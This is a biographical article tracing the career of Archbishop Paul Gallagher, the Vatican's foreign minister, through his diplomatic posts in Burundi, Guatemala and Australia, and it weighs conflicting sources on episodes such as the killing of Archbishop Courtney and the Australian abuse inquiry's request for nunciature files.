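# Paul Richard Gallagher: from Liverpool priest to Vatican foreign minister

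## From Liverpool to the papal diplomatic service, 1954–2004

Paul Richard Gallagher (born in Liverpool on 23 January 1954) is a Catholic archbishop and the Holy See's Secretary for Relations with States. He runs the pope's dealings with governments, and journalists usually call him the Vatican's foreign minister. Pope Francis appointed him on 8 November 2014, and he has kept the job under Francis's successor, Leo XIV. According to Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher urges nations to rediscover courage to negotiate*, at the start of December 2026 he was addressing ministers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a security body that includes Russia and the United States. Before 2014 he had spent thirty years in the papal diplomatic service, the last ten as an ambassador. The first twenty years are the least documented part of his career, and several details in circulation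 about them are wrong.

### The pope's ambassadors

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope. Under international law, it can sign treaties and exchange ambassadors. It is distinct from Vatican City State, the small territory in Rome that the pope also rules, and its diplomacy does not depend on that territory. Italy took Rome in 1870 and recognised the pope's sovereignty over Vatican City only in 1929. Between those dates, the popes governed no recognised state but continued to make treaties, including a concordat (an agreement on the Church's legal position in a country) with Serbia in June 1914.

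The Holy See both receives and sends diplomats. Catholic World Report's *Leo XIV to new ambassadors* (2026) records that Pope Leo received five new ambassadors on 3 December 2026. In *Helping Pope Francis*, Nigel Baker (2015), then Britain's ambassador to the Holy See, described a papal service present in some 130 countries, though with far fewer diplomats than other services of global reach. No other world religion has anything comparable. *Priorities of Vatican diplomacy* (2026), an editorial in the British Catholic weekly The Tablet, grants that this looks like an anomaly but says governments think the contact adds value.

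In a lecture in Rome, which Carol Glatz (2024) reported in *Faith and peace meet in papal diplomacy, archbishop says*, Gallagher explained the Church's reasons for taking part in diplomacy. He began with the pope's right of "active and passive legation", the right to send and receive envoys, and tied it to Christ's command to preach the gospel to the whole world. But he said papal diplomacy uses secular means to reach political aims and should not be judged by how far it spreads the faith. He also said the Holy See makes a habit of never being the side that breaks off relations. When eastern Europe came under Soviet control, the Holy See tried to keep its representatives there, but the governments of Hungary, Bulgaria, Romania and Czechoslovakia removed them.

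A nuncio is the pope's ambassador to a state and heads a mission called a nunciature. He deals with the government, as any ambassador does, but he also represents the pope to the Catholic Church in that country, a task with no real equivalent in a British or French embassy. In Catholic Voice's *Archbishop Balvo takes up appointment as Nuncio to Australia*, Charles Balvo, an American who became nuncio to Australia in 2022, said that formal duties such as attending Anzac Day ceremonies took up little of his time. He said he spent most of it on Church work, which included visiting dioceses, celebrating Mass, giving talks and keeping the pope informed about both the Church and the wider society.

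Balvo thought the most important part was probably the search for new bishops. Bishops offer their resignation at 75. The nuncio then gathers information, much of it confidential, on possible successors and submits it to the pope, who makes the appointment. So a nuncio helps choose the people he will later work with. Gallagher described this side of the work to Vatican Radio (2014) as "explaining the local Church to Rome and explaining Rome to the local Church".

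Almost all nuncios trained at the Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy, on the Piazza della Minerva in Rome. When Francis made Georg Gänswein a nuncio in 2024, Gänswein became one of only six serving nuncios who had not studied there. The academy opened in 1701 for noble clergy, but students no longer need to be of noble birth. Bishops send priests, usually recently ordained, and the Secretariat of State, which handles the Holy See's political and diplomatic work, chooses whom to admit. Ten or twelve finish each year.

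The formal qualification is a doctorate in canon law, the Church's legal system, which students normally take at one of Rome's pontifical universities. The Academy adds practical training in diplomatic history and drafting, and a working knowledge of at least two foreign languages. The course lasts about four years, or two for a priest who already has the doctorate. After Gallagher's time, Pope Francis added a year of missionary work for those entering from 2020, and GCatholic's *Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy* lists the Cardinal Secretary of State, Pietro Parolin, as the school's Grand Chancellor since July 2025.

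Graduates first work under more senior diplomats in a series of nunciatures, often with a spell in Rome. A pope then makes them nuncios (ambassadors) and, at the same time, titular archbishops, who hold the title of a former diocese but govern no territory. Reaching that rank took Balvo about eighteen years and Gallagher nearly twenty.

### Liverpool and Rome, 1954–1984

Gallagher went to St Francis Xavier's College, a Jesuit grammar school in Liverpool. He has spoken about becoming a priest mainly in two interviews he gave in Australia in 2014, when he was sixty and recalling a decision he had made as a teenager. He gave one to *Kairos Catholic Journal*, the magazine of the Melbourne archdiocese, and Gerard O'Connell (2014) quoted from it in the American Jesuit magazine *America*. Gallagher traced his decision to Christ's words about a man who gives his life for his friends, and reasoned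 that entering the priesthood would be "an act of love to my friends".

He gave much the same account to Cradio, an Australian Catholic audio service. Faith had always mattered to him, but in his teens it became "something very dynamic", and he felt he was being asked what he meant to do with it. He answered that he wanted to share it with his friends. Neither account mentions diplomacy.

He considered joining the Jesuits or the Benedictines, but chose the diocesan priesthood after taking part in a vocations programme in the Liverpool archdiocese. A diocesan priest answers to his local bishop rather than to the superiors of a religious order, and normally works in that bishop's parishes. Gallagher would therefore need the archbishop of Liverpool's permission to work anywhere other than a Liverpool parish.

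The archdiocese sent him to train in Rome. He lived at the Venerable English College, the seminary there for students from England and Wales, and took degrees in philosophy and theology at the Jesuit-run Gregorian University. Archbishop Derek Worlock ordained him in Liverpool's Metropolitan Cathedral of Christ the King on 31 July 1977, when he was 23.

His first appointment was as assistant priest at Holy Name parish in Fazakerley, in north Liverpool. His duties included a chaplaincy at Fazakerley Hospital, now University Hospital Aintree, according to the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales profile *Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher STL JCD*. The profile lists the appointment directly after his ordination, which suggests that he started in 1977.

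Gallagher probably began parish work in 1979. Mark Drew, a priest writing in the Catholic Herald in 2014, remembered first meeting him that year, when Gallagher was returning to Liverpool from Rome with a licentiate (the degree below a doctorate) in spirituality. Drew was writing thirty-five years later, but he had reason to remember the year because he was about to enter the English College himself. The bishops' conference also lists Gallagher as STL, a licentiate in theology, which is consistent with Drew's account. If this is right, Gallagher went back to Rome after his ordination and finished the degree before taking up parish work.

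Drew adds that Gallagher was back in Rome by 1982. He therefore spent about three years in Fazakerley, a working-class district with a large hospital at its centre, where he shared the chaplaincy with others. This was his only period of parish work before he joined the diplomatic service.

He kept his ties with the city, however. When he returned in July 2023 to become an honorary canon of the cathedral, parishioners from his old parish attended the Mass. The Archdiocese of Liverpool's *Archbishop Paul Gallagher returns to Liverpool for installation as an Honorary Canon* (2023) quotes Archbishop Malcolm McMahon calling him "still very much part of the Archdiocese".

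Drew says that Gallagher, then an assistant priest in Fazakerley, came to the Academy because Worlock had spotted his talents, which matches the usual procedure. Gallagher himself said in the *Kairos* interview that he had "always been interested in politics as a kid" and thought diplomacy might be something useful to do.

In the 2014 radio interview, Gallagher doubted that being a papal diplomat is a vocation. He called it a valid ministry, but said that a priest has to guard his priestly vocation "jealously" while doing it if he is to do any good. According to Glatz's report of the 2024 lecture, he described Vatican diplomacy as a vocation with a spiritual mandate, but he may not have changed his mind. The lecture was about the institution and its history, and the phrase is Glatz's paraphrase, whereas in 2014 he was talking about his own life in his own words. The earlier remark is therefore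 the better guide to how he sees his career.

At the Academy he overlapped with Parolin, an Italian a year younger. He also earned a doctorate in canon law from the Gregorian. On 1 May 1984, aged 30, he entered the diplomatic service.

### Junior posts, 1984–2004

GLOBSEC, a Central European security forum, gives the fullest dates for the next twenty years in a short biography published when he spoke there in 2023. The biography lists him at the nunciatures in Tanzania (1984–1988), Uruguay (1988–1991) and the Philippines (1991–1995), then at the Secretariat of State in Rome (1995–2000), then in Strasbourg. Other profiles give the same sequence but say almost nothing about what he did in any of these places.

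The only detail available about Gallagher's time in Tanzania is doubtful. According to a notice by the Church's missionary news agency, Fides (2004), he started there as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission when the ambassador is away or the post is vacant. A junior diplomat may well stand in this way for a few weeks, but it would be an odd first appointment for someone just out of the Academy, and the other profiles do not mention it. It seems more likely that "chargé d'affaires" is a loose translation of a more junior title.

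His daily work has to be inferred from what nunciatures do. They report to Rome on the country's politics and Church, assemble files on possible bishops, and handle the related correspondence. A priest on the staff would have done a share of all this under the nuncio's direction. The published profiles contain no anecdotes from his time in Uruguay.

Gallagher's time in Manila is slightly better documented, because he was there for World Youth Day in January 1995, when John Paul II came to the city. O'Connell mentions his presence but does not say whether he helped to organise the visit. Soon afterwards the pope called him to Rome.

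Gallagher later spoke about these years in general terms. He told Vatican Radio in 2014 that nunciatures show "a microcosm" of the world's problems, and that working in several of them had persuaded him that the problems are connected. He saw conflicts growing out of poverty and underdevelopment, and people driven to desperate situations when their ambitions failed. He also said that the nuncios he had served under had inspired him, but he named none from this period.

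In Rome he joined the Section for Relations with States, the part of the Secretariat of State that deals with governments and international organisations. The French archbishop Jean-Louis Tauran headed the section. The profiles do not specify which countries or subjects Gallagher handled. He remembered his colleagues warmly, saying that most were highly motivated, though there was "the occasional careerist".

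Parolin was one of those colleagues throughout the five years, which was the most important part of the posting for Gallagher's later career. By 2014 Parolin was Cardinal Secretary of State, and the new Secretary for Relations with States would work directly under him. Drew thought it safe to assume that Parolin had noticed Gallagher's abilities in the 1990s. That assumption is reasonable, but Drew offered no evidence that Parolin had asked for Gallagher.

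GLOBSEC, O'Connell and Vatican Radio all place Gallagher in Rome from 1995 to 2000. A biographical claim circulating online instead has him promoted to counsellor, first class, on 1 May 1997 while working at the nunciature in Burundi. The promotion is believable, since the date is exactly thirteen years after he entered the service, but the location is almost certainly wrong. Fides listed his earlier postings on 22 January 2004, the day he became nuncio to Burundi, and would hardly have left out a previous stay there. Someone probably attached his later post to the earlier promotion.

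In 2000 John Paul II sent him to Strasbourg as special envoy and permanent observer to the Council of Europe, where he replaced an Irish priest, Michael Courtney. Fides, GLOBSEC and O'Connell date the appointment to 15 July. Catholic-Hierarchy's *Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher*, an entry in a widely used database of bishops, gives 18 August, the date of the Holy See Press Office bulletin announcing it. Most likely the pope made the appointment on 15 July and the press office published it five weeks later, so 15 July is the better date to use.

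Sources also disagree about which institution he was sent to. Fides, GLOBSEC, the bishops' conference and Baker all name the Council of Europe, and there is no real doubt that they are correct. Vatican Radio wrote in 2014 that he had been an observer at the European Parliament, and so did O'Connell, who named the Council of Europe correctly further down the same article. The mistake is understandable, because both bodies meet in Strasbourg and Francis was about to visit both that November. The Parliament is the elected assembly of the European Union, while the Council of Europe is separate from the EU, older and has more members. The Council works mainly on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and includes the European Court of Human Rights.

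An observer can follow the organisation's meetings and present the Holy See's point of view, but cannot vote. Unlike in his earlier foreign posts, Gallagher dealt with many governments at once, had no local Church to look after, and was the Holy See's representative in his own right. The profiles record no particular speeches or negotiations from his three and a half years there.

The post seems to lead to promotion. Courtney left it to become a nuncio, and so did Gallagher, whom John Paul II named archbishop and nuncio to Burundi in January 2004. Marco Ganci, the observer from 2019, became an archbishop-elect on 30 November 2026.

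### The first English nuncio from the Academy?

That appointment gave Gallagher a distinction that profiles of him often repeat, in two versions. O'Connell called him the first English priest to graduate from the Academy and rise through the ranks to become a nuncio. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Paul Gallagher named nuncio to Australia* called him the first "English born nuncio" to train there. The two claims differ, and only one is correct.

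Rafael Merry del Val was born in London in 1865 and lived in England until 1878. He later attended Ushaw College, a seminary in County Durham, was president of the Academy from 1899 to 1903, and became Cardinal Secretary of State at 38. Gallagher holds him up as a model. Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher recalls Cardinal Merry del Val’s example of diplomacy* reports that in Assisi in September 2026, Gallagher credited a 1926 meeting between Merry del Val and an Italian minister with helping to prepare the 1929 settlement between Italy and the papacy.

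Merry del Val does not disprove the claim, because he was never a nuncio. He worked as a secretary in nunciatures, was apostolic delegate to Canada from 1897 to 1899, and later headed the Secretariat of State. A delegate represents the pope to the local Church but, unlike a nuncio, is not also an ambassador to the government. It is also debatable whether Merry del Val counts as English, since his father was a Spanish nobleman working at Spain's legation in London.

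Gallagher was not the first English-born nuncio to have trained at the Academy, so the Vatican Radio version is false. John Bulaitis, born in London in 1933, entered the Academy in 1961 and became nuncio to Chad in 1981, twenty-three years before Gallagher went to Burundi. Bulaitis later represented the pope in Iran, Korea and Albania, among other places.

O'Connell's version can be defended if "English priest" means a priest of an English diocese. Bulaitis was a priest of the Lithuanian diocese of Kaišiadorys, and reference works describe him as Lithuanian. Michael Fitzgerald, an English-born nuncio of Gallagher's own time, did not attend the Academy. By this definition, neither man preceded Gallagher, nor did Merry del Val. Gallagher appears to have been the first priest of an English diocese to go from the Academy to the rank of nuncio, but this is based on a check of the likely candidates,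 not of every graduate since 1701.

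## Nuncio in Burundi and Guatemala, 2004–2012

Gallagher's first post as a nuncio was in Burundi, where gunmen had killed his predecessor, Archbishop Michael Courtney, an Irishman he had also succeeded in Strasbourg. Courtney died on 29 December 2003 after an ambush south of Bujumbura, then the capital. John Paul II named Gallagher to replace him on 22 January 2004, and Gallagher was consecrated titular archbishop of Hodelm on 13 March. In April the Irish Times reporter Deaglán de Bréadún found Courtney's Land Rover still in the nunciature garage, with bullet holes in the door and blood on the back seat. He wrote in *Burundi Murder had all the hallmarks of a professional hit* that he supposed the new nuncio would decide what to do with it.

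### The killing of Michael Courtney

Burundi's civil war began in 1993, when Tutsi soldiers murdered Melchior Ndadaye, a Hutu and the country's first elected president. The war was mainly between Hutu rebel groups and an army dominated by the Tutsi minority. Courtney arrived in December 2000 and became a mediator whom both sides trusted. According to *Who was the slain nuncio Archbishop Courtney?* (2025), Clerical Whispers' repost of an article by Luke Coppen in The Pillar, he helped free a kidnapped bishop in 2002. He was about to move to Cuba at the end of 2003, but he believed the last rebel group still fighting, the National Liberation Forces (FNL), was close to a settlement, so he cancelled his Christmas leave and got permission to stay another month.

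On 29 December Courtney went to a priest's funeral in the south, and a local bishop begged him not to drive back. According to WWRN's *Catholic church says rebels "executed" Vatican ambassador to Burundi*, an Agence France-Presse report, he replied that he would wear his bishop's vestments so that nobody who shot him could claim not to have known who he was. Near the town of Minago, gunmen opened fire on his car, which carried the Vatican flag and diplomatic plates. Courtney died in hospital in Bujumbura. A priest travelling with him suffered minor injuries, while the driver and a hitchhiker were unhurt.

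The government and the FNL blamed each other at once. President Domitien Ndayizeye said the killing was no accident. The Mail & Guardian's *Papal envoy shot dead in Burundi ambush* (2003) quotes the FNL's spokesman, Pasteur Habimana, replying that the rebels knew where Courtney lived and "could have killed him if we wished". He later asked for a neutral international inquiry. According to Independent Catholic News' *Burundi*, he also asked why the army had told people to leave the area of the ambush.

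Most of the Church in Burundi sided with the government on this. Archbishop Ntamwana, the head of the bishops' conference, called the shooting "a real execution" and pointed to the nuncio's appeals to the FNL to stop fighting. (The Irish Times later attributed almost the same sentence to the nuncio in Uganda. It looks like one statement was translated twice and credited to two men.) Local Church sources told Agenzia Fides (2004) that armed men had come down from FNL-held hills to wait for the car, and that Courtney died because he was working for peace. Five days later, in Agenzia Fides' *In Burundi pendulum of war swings dangerously high* (2004), local sources still thought the gunmen were professionals who knew their target, but would not say who had sent them before the official inquiry.

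That inquiry's conclusion contradicted the account of a captured suspect. In early February the army captured Dieudonné Hakizimana, a wounded man of about twenty, and presented him as an FNL fighter. The Irish Times' *Rebel in Burundi describes ambush on nuncio* reports that he said from his hospital bed that his unit had orders to stop every car and shoot at any that did not stop. He told another agency that nobody had ordered the nuncio's death, that he had never been to school and knew nothing about the flag, and that the news dismayed his camp. The government commission interviewed him and twenty other witnesses. Its draft report, which Catholic News Agency (2004) described from an Associated Press story, still concluded that the rebels had killed Courtney deliberately because of the flag. The FNL denied that Hakizimana was one of its men. He was also speaking as a prisoner of the FNL's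 enemy, though his account was less useful to the government than the commission's version.

Two other theories held that the motive was corruption. Irish journalists had heard that Courtney was looking into fraud over money for a Catholic university, which Burundi's foreign minister dismissed. In 2006 a Burundian journalist, unnamed and in hiding, accused people at the top of the government of planning the murder, which officials denied, according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's summary of the case. *Journalist accuses former Burundi president over papal nuncio murder* (2006), a copy of the story on the blog Dominus Jesus Christus, shows that his main evidence, which outsiders could not check, was a telephone call in which a cousin, an army captain, said he had led the killers.

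An inquest into Courtney's death opened in his home town of Nenagh in May 2009. The jury found only that he died of bullet wounds "fired by persons unknown", according to The Irish Times' *Archbishop's killing a 'random' attack*, though accounts often say the inquest found the attack to be random. The coroner, Dr Louis Courtney, who was the archbishop's brother, said he believed the attackers wanted food, clothes or other supplies. He said that gunmen had ambushed other cars on that road the same day, and that the flag was too small for a man lying in the bush to see. An old friend of the archbishop objected in a letter in the Irish Examiner, *Coroner's view on archbishop's killing queried*, that every report at the time had suggested a planned attack.

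The best evidence that Courtney was targeted is that de Bréadún saw three bullet holes in the car's rear right-hand door, where Courtney had been sitting, and no mark on the front door. But some of the claims used to argue that it was an execution were wrong or doubtful. Fides' sources said that only Courtney was hit, although the priest was wounded too. The local governor said the attackers shot out the tyres and then walked up to kill Courtney, but de Bréadún thought the gunman had fired from the ground, and heard that the car went on for about 100 metres.

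FNL fighters probably fired the shots, given the place and Hakizimana's account, but it is still unclear whether they knew who was in the car. The Church has not settled that question. In August 2025 Cardinal Parolin inaugurated a memorial to Courtney at Minago, with a plaque inscribed "he gave his life for peace".

### The peace process and the 2006 speech

The Arusha agreement of August 2000 set the framework for ending the war. Under it, the Tutsi president, Pierre Buyoya, handed over to his Hutu deputy, Ndayizeye, in April 2003. That November the largest rebel group, the Forces for the Defence of Democracy (FDD), accepted a share of political power and posts in the security forces, according to CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2003* (2004). The FNL stayed out, and Human Rights Watch reported that the FNL's attack on Bujumbura in July 2003 left more than 300 people dead.

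Burundi held elections in 2005, about a year after Gallagher arrived. The FDD, now a political party called the CNDD-FDD, won, and its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, became president in August. Its victory made a deal with the FNL harder to reach, because the two Hutu movements were rivals. The International Crisis Group's *Burundi* (2007) reports that the FNL had agreed a ceasefire with Ndayizeye in May 2005, but rejected the election results and stepped up its attacks. In October Nkurunziza gave it three weeks to disarm, then sent in the army.

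Tanzania pressed both sides to negotiate. On 18 June 2006 Nkurunziza and the FNL's leader, Agathon Rwasa, signed an agreement in principle to reach a full ceasefire by 1 July. They missed the deadline and were still negotiating when Gallagher made the most substantial public statement of his five years in the country.

Gallagher spoke in Bujumbura on 26 July 2006 at a conference on Catholic peacebuilding held in memory of his predecessor, Archbishop Michael Aidan Courtney. The nunciature helped organise the conference, and the Catholic Peacebuilding Network's *Archbishop Michael Aidan Courtney Memorial Conference on Catholic Peacebuilding* lists fourteen bishops among those attending. His speech, which the network published as *The Search for Peace in Burundi* (2006), opens with an apology for addressing people who knew more about the subject than he did. He said the conference had a "double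 poignancy" for the nunciature and for himself, but offered no view on who had killed Courtney.

Gallagher saw two parallel processes: ordinary people rebuilding their lives alongside neighbours and others, and formal politics, from Arusha through the 2003 ceasefire to the elections. He hoped they would "meet in time and not at infinity". Each needed the other, but he gave most of the credit to Burundians' own will for peace, which he called the "indispensable foundation" of the recent success.

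The speech was boldest on the causes of the war. Gallagher argued that Burundians had never correctly diagnosed their disease, so each remission had been short and each relapse worse. "Simple ethnicity now seems an inadequate explanation", he said, and he added region, clan, kinship and "vested political interest". Sharing out posts between Hutu and Tutsi should end the war if it is only a quarrel between the two groups, but if it is also a struggle over power and resources, a country can balance its army and cabinet perfectly and still go back to fighting.

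He put poverty first among the problems to tackle, because people worried about survival are easy to manipulate. He thought a campaign against it could also unite them against real rather than imagined enemies. Education would raise expectations that only new jobs could meet, and without those jobs talented people would leave. Burundi also needed closer ties with its neighbours, because it might not stay stable in an unstable region. He named impunity as a major cause of the country's troubles, one that had shaped how people thought, and he hoped the planned truth and reconciliation commission would help restore a normal system of justice.

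A few days earlier, Nkurunziza had told Gallagher that politics could not win people over to reconciliation and that this was a job for the religious bodies. Gallagher agreed that the Church should help, but he told a hall full of clergy that there was "healing and reconciliation to be completed within Church first". He did not say what the clergy had to be reconciled about, but he pointed to reconciliation projects among priests and members of religious orders, and to the diocesan synods (formal consultations of clergy and laity) that the bishops had begun.

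Gallagher also didn't mention the FNL. This is a striking omission in a survey of the search for peace, since the group was still at war and the government blamed it for killing the man the conference commemorated. He may have thought it unwise for a diplomat to comment during the talks, but the omission made the outlook seem better than it was. He said Burundi was "rightly being hailed as an example" to other countries coming out of conflict, though he added that the long-term work remained even after a solution was adopted.

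Events over the next two years undercut the optimism. Within a month, the authorities arrested former president Ndayizeye over an alleged plot to kill his successor, the Mail & Guardian reported in *Burundi says it has evidence against ex-president* (2006). The government and the FNL signed a ceasefire on 7 September 2006, but the Crisis Group thought it looked more like a surrender than a peace agreement. It gave the FNL one month to demobilise, although absorbing the FDD into the army had taken thirteen, and it guaranteed the rebels no posts in the military command. The FNL walked out of the joint monitoring body in March 2007, and its delegation suddenly left Bujumbura in July. New talks in early 2008 broke down over immunity from prosecution, and fighting resumed in April.

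His diagnosis holds up better than his forecast. The fighting that continued after 2005 was largely between two movements that drew on the same Hutu community and were competing for power, which is what he meant by vested political interest. But ethnicity still mattered. The FNL's full name included the words "Party for the Liberation of the Hutu People", and Human Rights Watch's *Burundi*, a review of 2008, records that in November of that year the group was still refusing to enter politics without that name, although the constitution banned ethnic parties.

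He was also right about impunity. By the end of 2008 the consultations needed to set up the truth commission had not begun. But he was too hopeful about the security forces. He expected their "growing appreciation of human rights" to build public confidence, yet that same year soldiers killed 31 civilians in Muyinga. A military court convicted fifteen of the soldiers in October 2008, but no civilian official faced prosecution.

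### The shell that hit the nunciature

The best-known story about Gallagher's time in Burundi comes from the fighting of 2008, but reports from that April do not support it as told by either Vatican Radio or Christian Today. In 2012, Vatican Radio said that he "narrowly escaped death himself" as rebels shelling the presidential palace badly damaged the nunciature. Christian Today's *Pope appoints English Archbishop to senior Vatican post* says he survived a bomb.

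On Tuesday 22 April, government aircraft bombed FNL positions in the Rukoko marshes, about 20 kilometres north of Bujumbura. That night the rebels fired about a dozen shells at the city from the surrounding hills, their third attack on it in less than a week. At about 9.30 pm one landed in the inner courtyard of the nunciature. Agenzia Fides' *Nunciature also suffers damages from further attacks on Bujumbura* (2008) cites sources there who said the next day that the shell had broken windows but apparently caused no serious damage. They also said that the residence was empty because Gallagher was on sabbatical. The nunciature's secretary was just coming back to the house when the shell landed.

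VOA, the American broadcaster, also reported that the envoy was said to be travelling abroad. An unnamed Western diplomat, quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Burundi rebels shell capital* (2008), seems to disagree, saying that the nuncio "has already returned to his residence above the mission". The diplomat may have confused him with the secretary. The remark also does not show that Gallagher was in the building when the shell landed, and the nunciature's own staff were better placed to know where he was.

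The Holy See later listed the incident in the United Nations' *Report of serious violations of the protection, security and safety*, a record of attacks on its missions. The entry says that a mortar shell hit the building, "fortunately only causing material damage", and does not mention a narrow escape. The target given in the later story is probably wrong too. Fides' sources thought the rebels were aiming at the president's nearby residence, and said that the presidential palace was a kilometre away.

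Gallagher did not claim to have been in danger. "The attack hit us by mistake", he said in a statement of 29 April, printed in Agenzia Fides' *The Holy Father's words are an incentive for the international community* (2008). By "us" he presumably meant the mission, but readers who did not know he had been away could easily think he had survived the attack himself. He spent most of the statement thanking Benedict XVI for publicly appealing for dialogue in Burundi two days earlier, saying that the return to war had disheartened people, and warning that development projects under way with the European Union would fail unless the country became stable.

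The two sides signed another ceasefire on 25 May, after Tanzania expelled the FNL's leaders. There is no sign that Gallagher had a part in it, and he apparently did not act as a go-between, as his predecessor Courtney had. O'Connell, in his profile for America, described a more modest role, writing that Gallagher "sought to encourage the fragile peace process". The Crisis Group, describing the outside parties to the earlier talks, concentrated on Tanzania, South Africa, the African Union, the United Nations and the main donors.

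### Guatemala

Benedict XVI moved Gallagher to Guatemala on 19 February 2009. Gallagher had already worked in Uruguay, and the Nunciatura Apostólica en Guatemala's announcement, *Comunicado de la Nunciatura Apostólica de Guatemala* (2009), listed Spanish among his languages. According to Christian Today, he was at one point also considered a possible archbishop of Westminster, but Vincent Nichols was appointed to that post on 3 April 2009.

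Guatemala's civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996 and killed more than 200,000 people, most of them indigenous. Another 40,000 to 50,000 disappeared. The Church did much to document these crimes. Bishop Juan Gerardi led a project that collected testimony from survivors, and its April 1998 report held the army and its allies responsible for most of the atrocities. Two days after presenting it, Gerardi was beaten to death at his home. A court convicted three military men and a priest in 2001. Gallagher came to Guatemala from Burundi, where the murder of another churchman remained unexplained.

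His response to this legacy is hard to establish. O'Connell says that Gallagher tried to support the work of bringing out the truth and securing justice, but gives no example. He also says that Gallagher sought to help the Church and the population after natural disasters, but names none. Disasters in those years included Tropical Storm Agatha in 2010 and a severe earthquake in November 2012.

The best record of Gallagher's own views in Guatemala is a sermon he preached in Antigua on 11 October 2012, at the start of the Year of Faith. Benedict had called the Year to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the Second Vatican Council, the meeting of bishops that reformed much of Catholic life in the 1960s. In Gallagher (2012), *Homilía Inauguración del Año de la Fe*, he quotes John XXIII's opening words to the Council in Latin. The rest of the sermon is mostly about the Council, which he thought was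 still imperfectly carried out, and the need for Catholics to know their faith better.

Towards the end he described Guatemala as a society in conflict, "esclava de la violencia" (a slave to violence), and in need of hope, truth, justice and courage. He wanted faith and love to help protect the environment and combat machismo. He said the country badly needed more Christians in public life who knew and practised the Church's social teaching, though he accepted that not everyone had a vocation for politics.

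Gallagher mentioned neither the war nor Gerardi in the sermon. A congregation in Guatemala would have associated the words "truth" and "justice" with both, but he kept to general terms, as he had in Bujumbura when he spoke about impunity without naming anyone responsible. He was more direct about machismo and public life, where he told Catholics what to change in their own conduct.

His posting ended without public dispute. When Benedict named the French archbishop Nicolas Thevenin to replace him in January 2013, Gallagher had already been appointed to Australia. In its notice of the change, *Mons. Nicolas Henry Marie Denis Thevenin nombrado Nuncio Apostólico en Guatemala* (2013), Iglesia Católica en Guatemala thanked him for his "presence and accompaniment" over those years.

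## Nuncio in Australia and the child abuse inquiries, 2012–2014

Benedict XVI appointed Gallagher nuncio to Australia on 11 December 2012. Vatican Radio expected him to start in January, but O'Connell writes that he arrived two weeks before Francis's election, about the end of February 2013. Roughly a quarter of Australia's 22 million people called themselves Catholic, and their Church was under investigation for how it had dealt with priests who abused children. The state of Victoria already had a parliamentary inquiry. On 12 November 2012 the prime minister, Julia Gillard, had announced a national Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse. Nine days later New South Wales appointed a special commissioner to examine the handling of two priests from one diocese.

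In March 2014, a year after he arrived, Gallagher told *Kairos* that he had expected an enjoyable and challenging mission, but one "overshadowed by the scandals of sexual abuse and the Royal Commission". This was a recollection, but the Australian news in December 2012 would have given him reason to expect it.

Gallagher's predecessor, Giuseppe Lazzarotto, had been nuncio in Ireland, where critics accused him of not cooperating with state inquiries into abuse. The National Catholic Reporter, an American paper, wrote that many people took Gallagher's appointment as a sign that Rome wanted to do better. The victims' group SNAP hoped this was true but said it was "not optimistic". It also accused Lazzarotto of refusing to help the Royal Commission. That accusation is very unlikely to be right, because the commission had no members until January 2013.

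Vatican Radio, in the same item that made the mistaken claim about the Academy, also wrongly called Gallagher the first non-Italian to represent the Holy See in Australia. Ambrose De Paoli, who took up the post in 2005, was born in the United States, according to Agenzia Fides' *I am ready for mission in Australia says new Papal Nuncio* (2005). Catholic-Hierarchy's *Archbishop Ambrose Battista De Paoli* lists him as a priest of Miami. His Italian surname may explain the mistake.

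### The request for the nunciature's files

Margaret Cunneen, a senior prosecutor, chaired the New South Wales inquiry. Cunneen (2014), in *Special Commission of Inquiry into matters relating to the police investigation*, set out its two questions. The first was why a detective, Peter Fox, was told to stop investigating matters connected with Denis McAlinden and James Fletcher, two dead priests of the Maitland-Newcastle diocese, and whether that was appropriate. The second was whether Church officials had helped or obstructed the police. News reports often described the inquiry more broadly, as an investigation of abuse by the two priests.

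She turned to the nunciature because of McAlinden's career. McAlinden, an Irishman, came to Australia in 1949. The National Catholic Reporter wrote that his diocese knew by 1953 that he was a risk to children, yet moved him from parish to parish for more than forty years. He also spent time in Papua New Guinea and New Zealand. He was acquitted of charges in Western Australia in 1992 and died in 2005 without a conviction.

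In 1995 McAlinden was working as a priest in a remote diocese in the Philippines, although his own bishop, Leo Clarke, had suspended him. Clarke could not reach the bishop there, so in May he asked the nuncio in Canberra, Franco Brambilla, to have the nuncio in the Philippines tell the local bishop that McAlinden was to lose his authority to minister and return to England. Bishop Michael Malone asked Brambilla for similar help in June. The inquiry had found traces of these exchanges and thought the nunciature might hold more.

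On 29 August 2013 the inquiry asked Archbishop Gerhard Müller for any documents on complaints or suspicions of child sexual abuse by either priest. Müller headed the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department with sole responsibility for cases of child abuse by clergy. The inquiry sent Gallagher the same request the next day. He answered on 2 September that he would refer the request to his superiors and write again when Rome replied. The inquiry wrote to both men again on 22 October.

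In his substantive answer, dated 13 November, Gallagher wrote that the Holy See encouraged Church bodies to cooperate and that he understood why the inquiry wanted the information. But the nunciature was a diplomatic mission, and he cited Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes a mission's archives "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". He added that the nunciature would still be pleased to consider "specific requests", provided nobody expected it to hand over internal communications.

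The state's Crown Solicitor, Ian Knight, replied for the inquiry the next day. He said the requests were already specific and asked what "internal communications" meant. He warned that if the phrase covered letters between the diocese and the Holy See, the restriction might make the exercise much less useful. He also asked whether Gallagher was answering for Müller's department as well as for himself. Knight enclosed a transcript from May, in which Cardinal George Pell, then archbishop of Sydney, had guaranteed that the Royal Commission would get "every document the Vatican had". Pell had declined to extend that guarantee even to the Victorian inquiry he was addressing. Knight conceded that his own inquiry was a separate body but trusted that the spirit of cooperation would apply to it.

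On 6 December Gallagher sent copies of the nunciature's documents on both priests, fourteen weeks after the first request and about three weeks after Knight's letter.

The public learned of these events out of order. On Monday 16 December the inquiry released a bundle of exhibits that apparently ended with Knight's letter of 14 November. Cunneen's report lists the letter of 6 December as a separate exhibit. Three days after the release, Crittenden (2013) wrote in The Guardian that Gallagher was claiming diplomatic immunity, in *Vatican's representative seeks immunity over sex abuse inquiry*. His version for the National Catholic Reporter, *Australian Abuse Inquiry Faces Diplomatic Standoff with Vatican* (2013), said that a standoff appeared to have developed.

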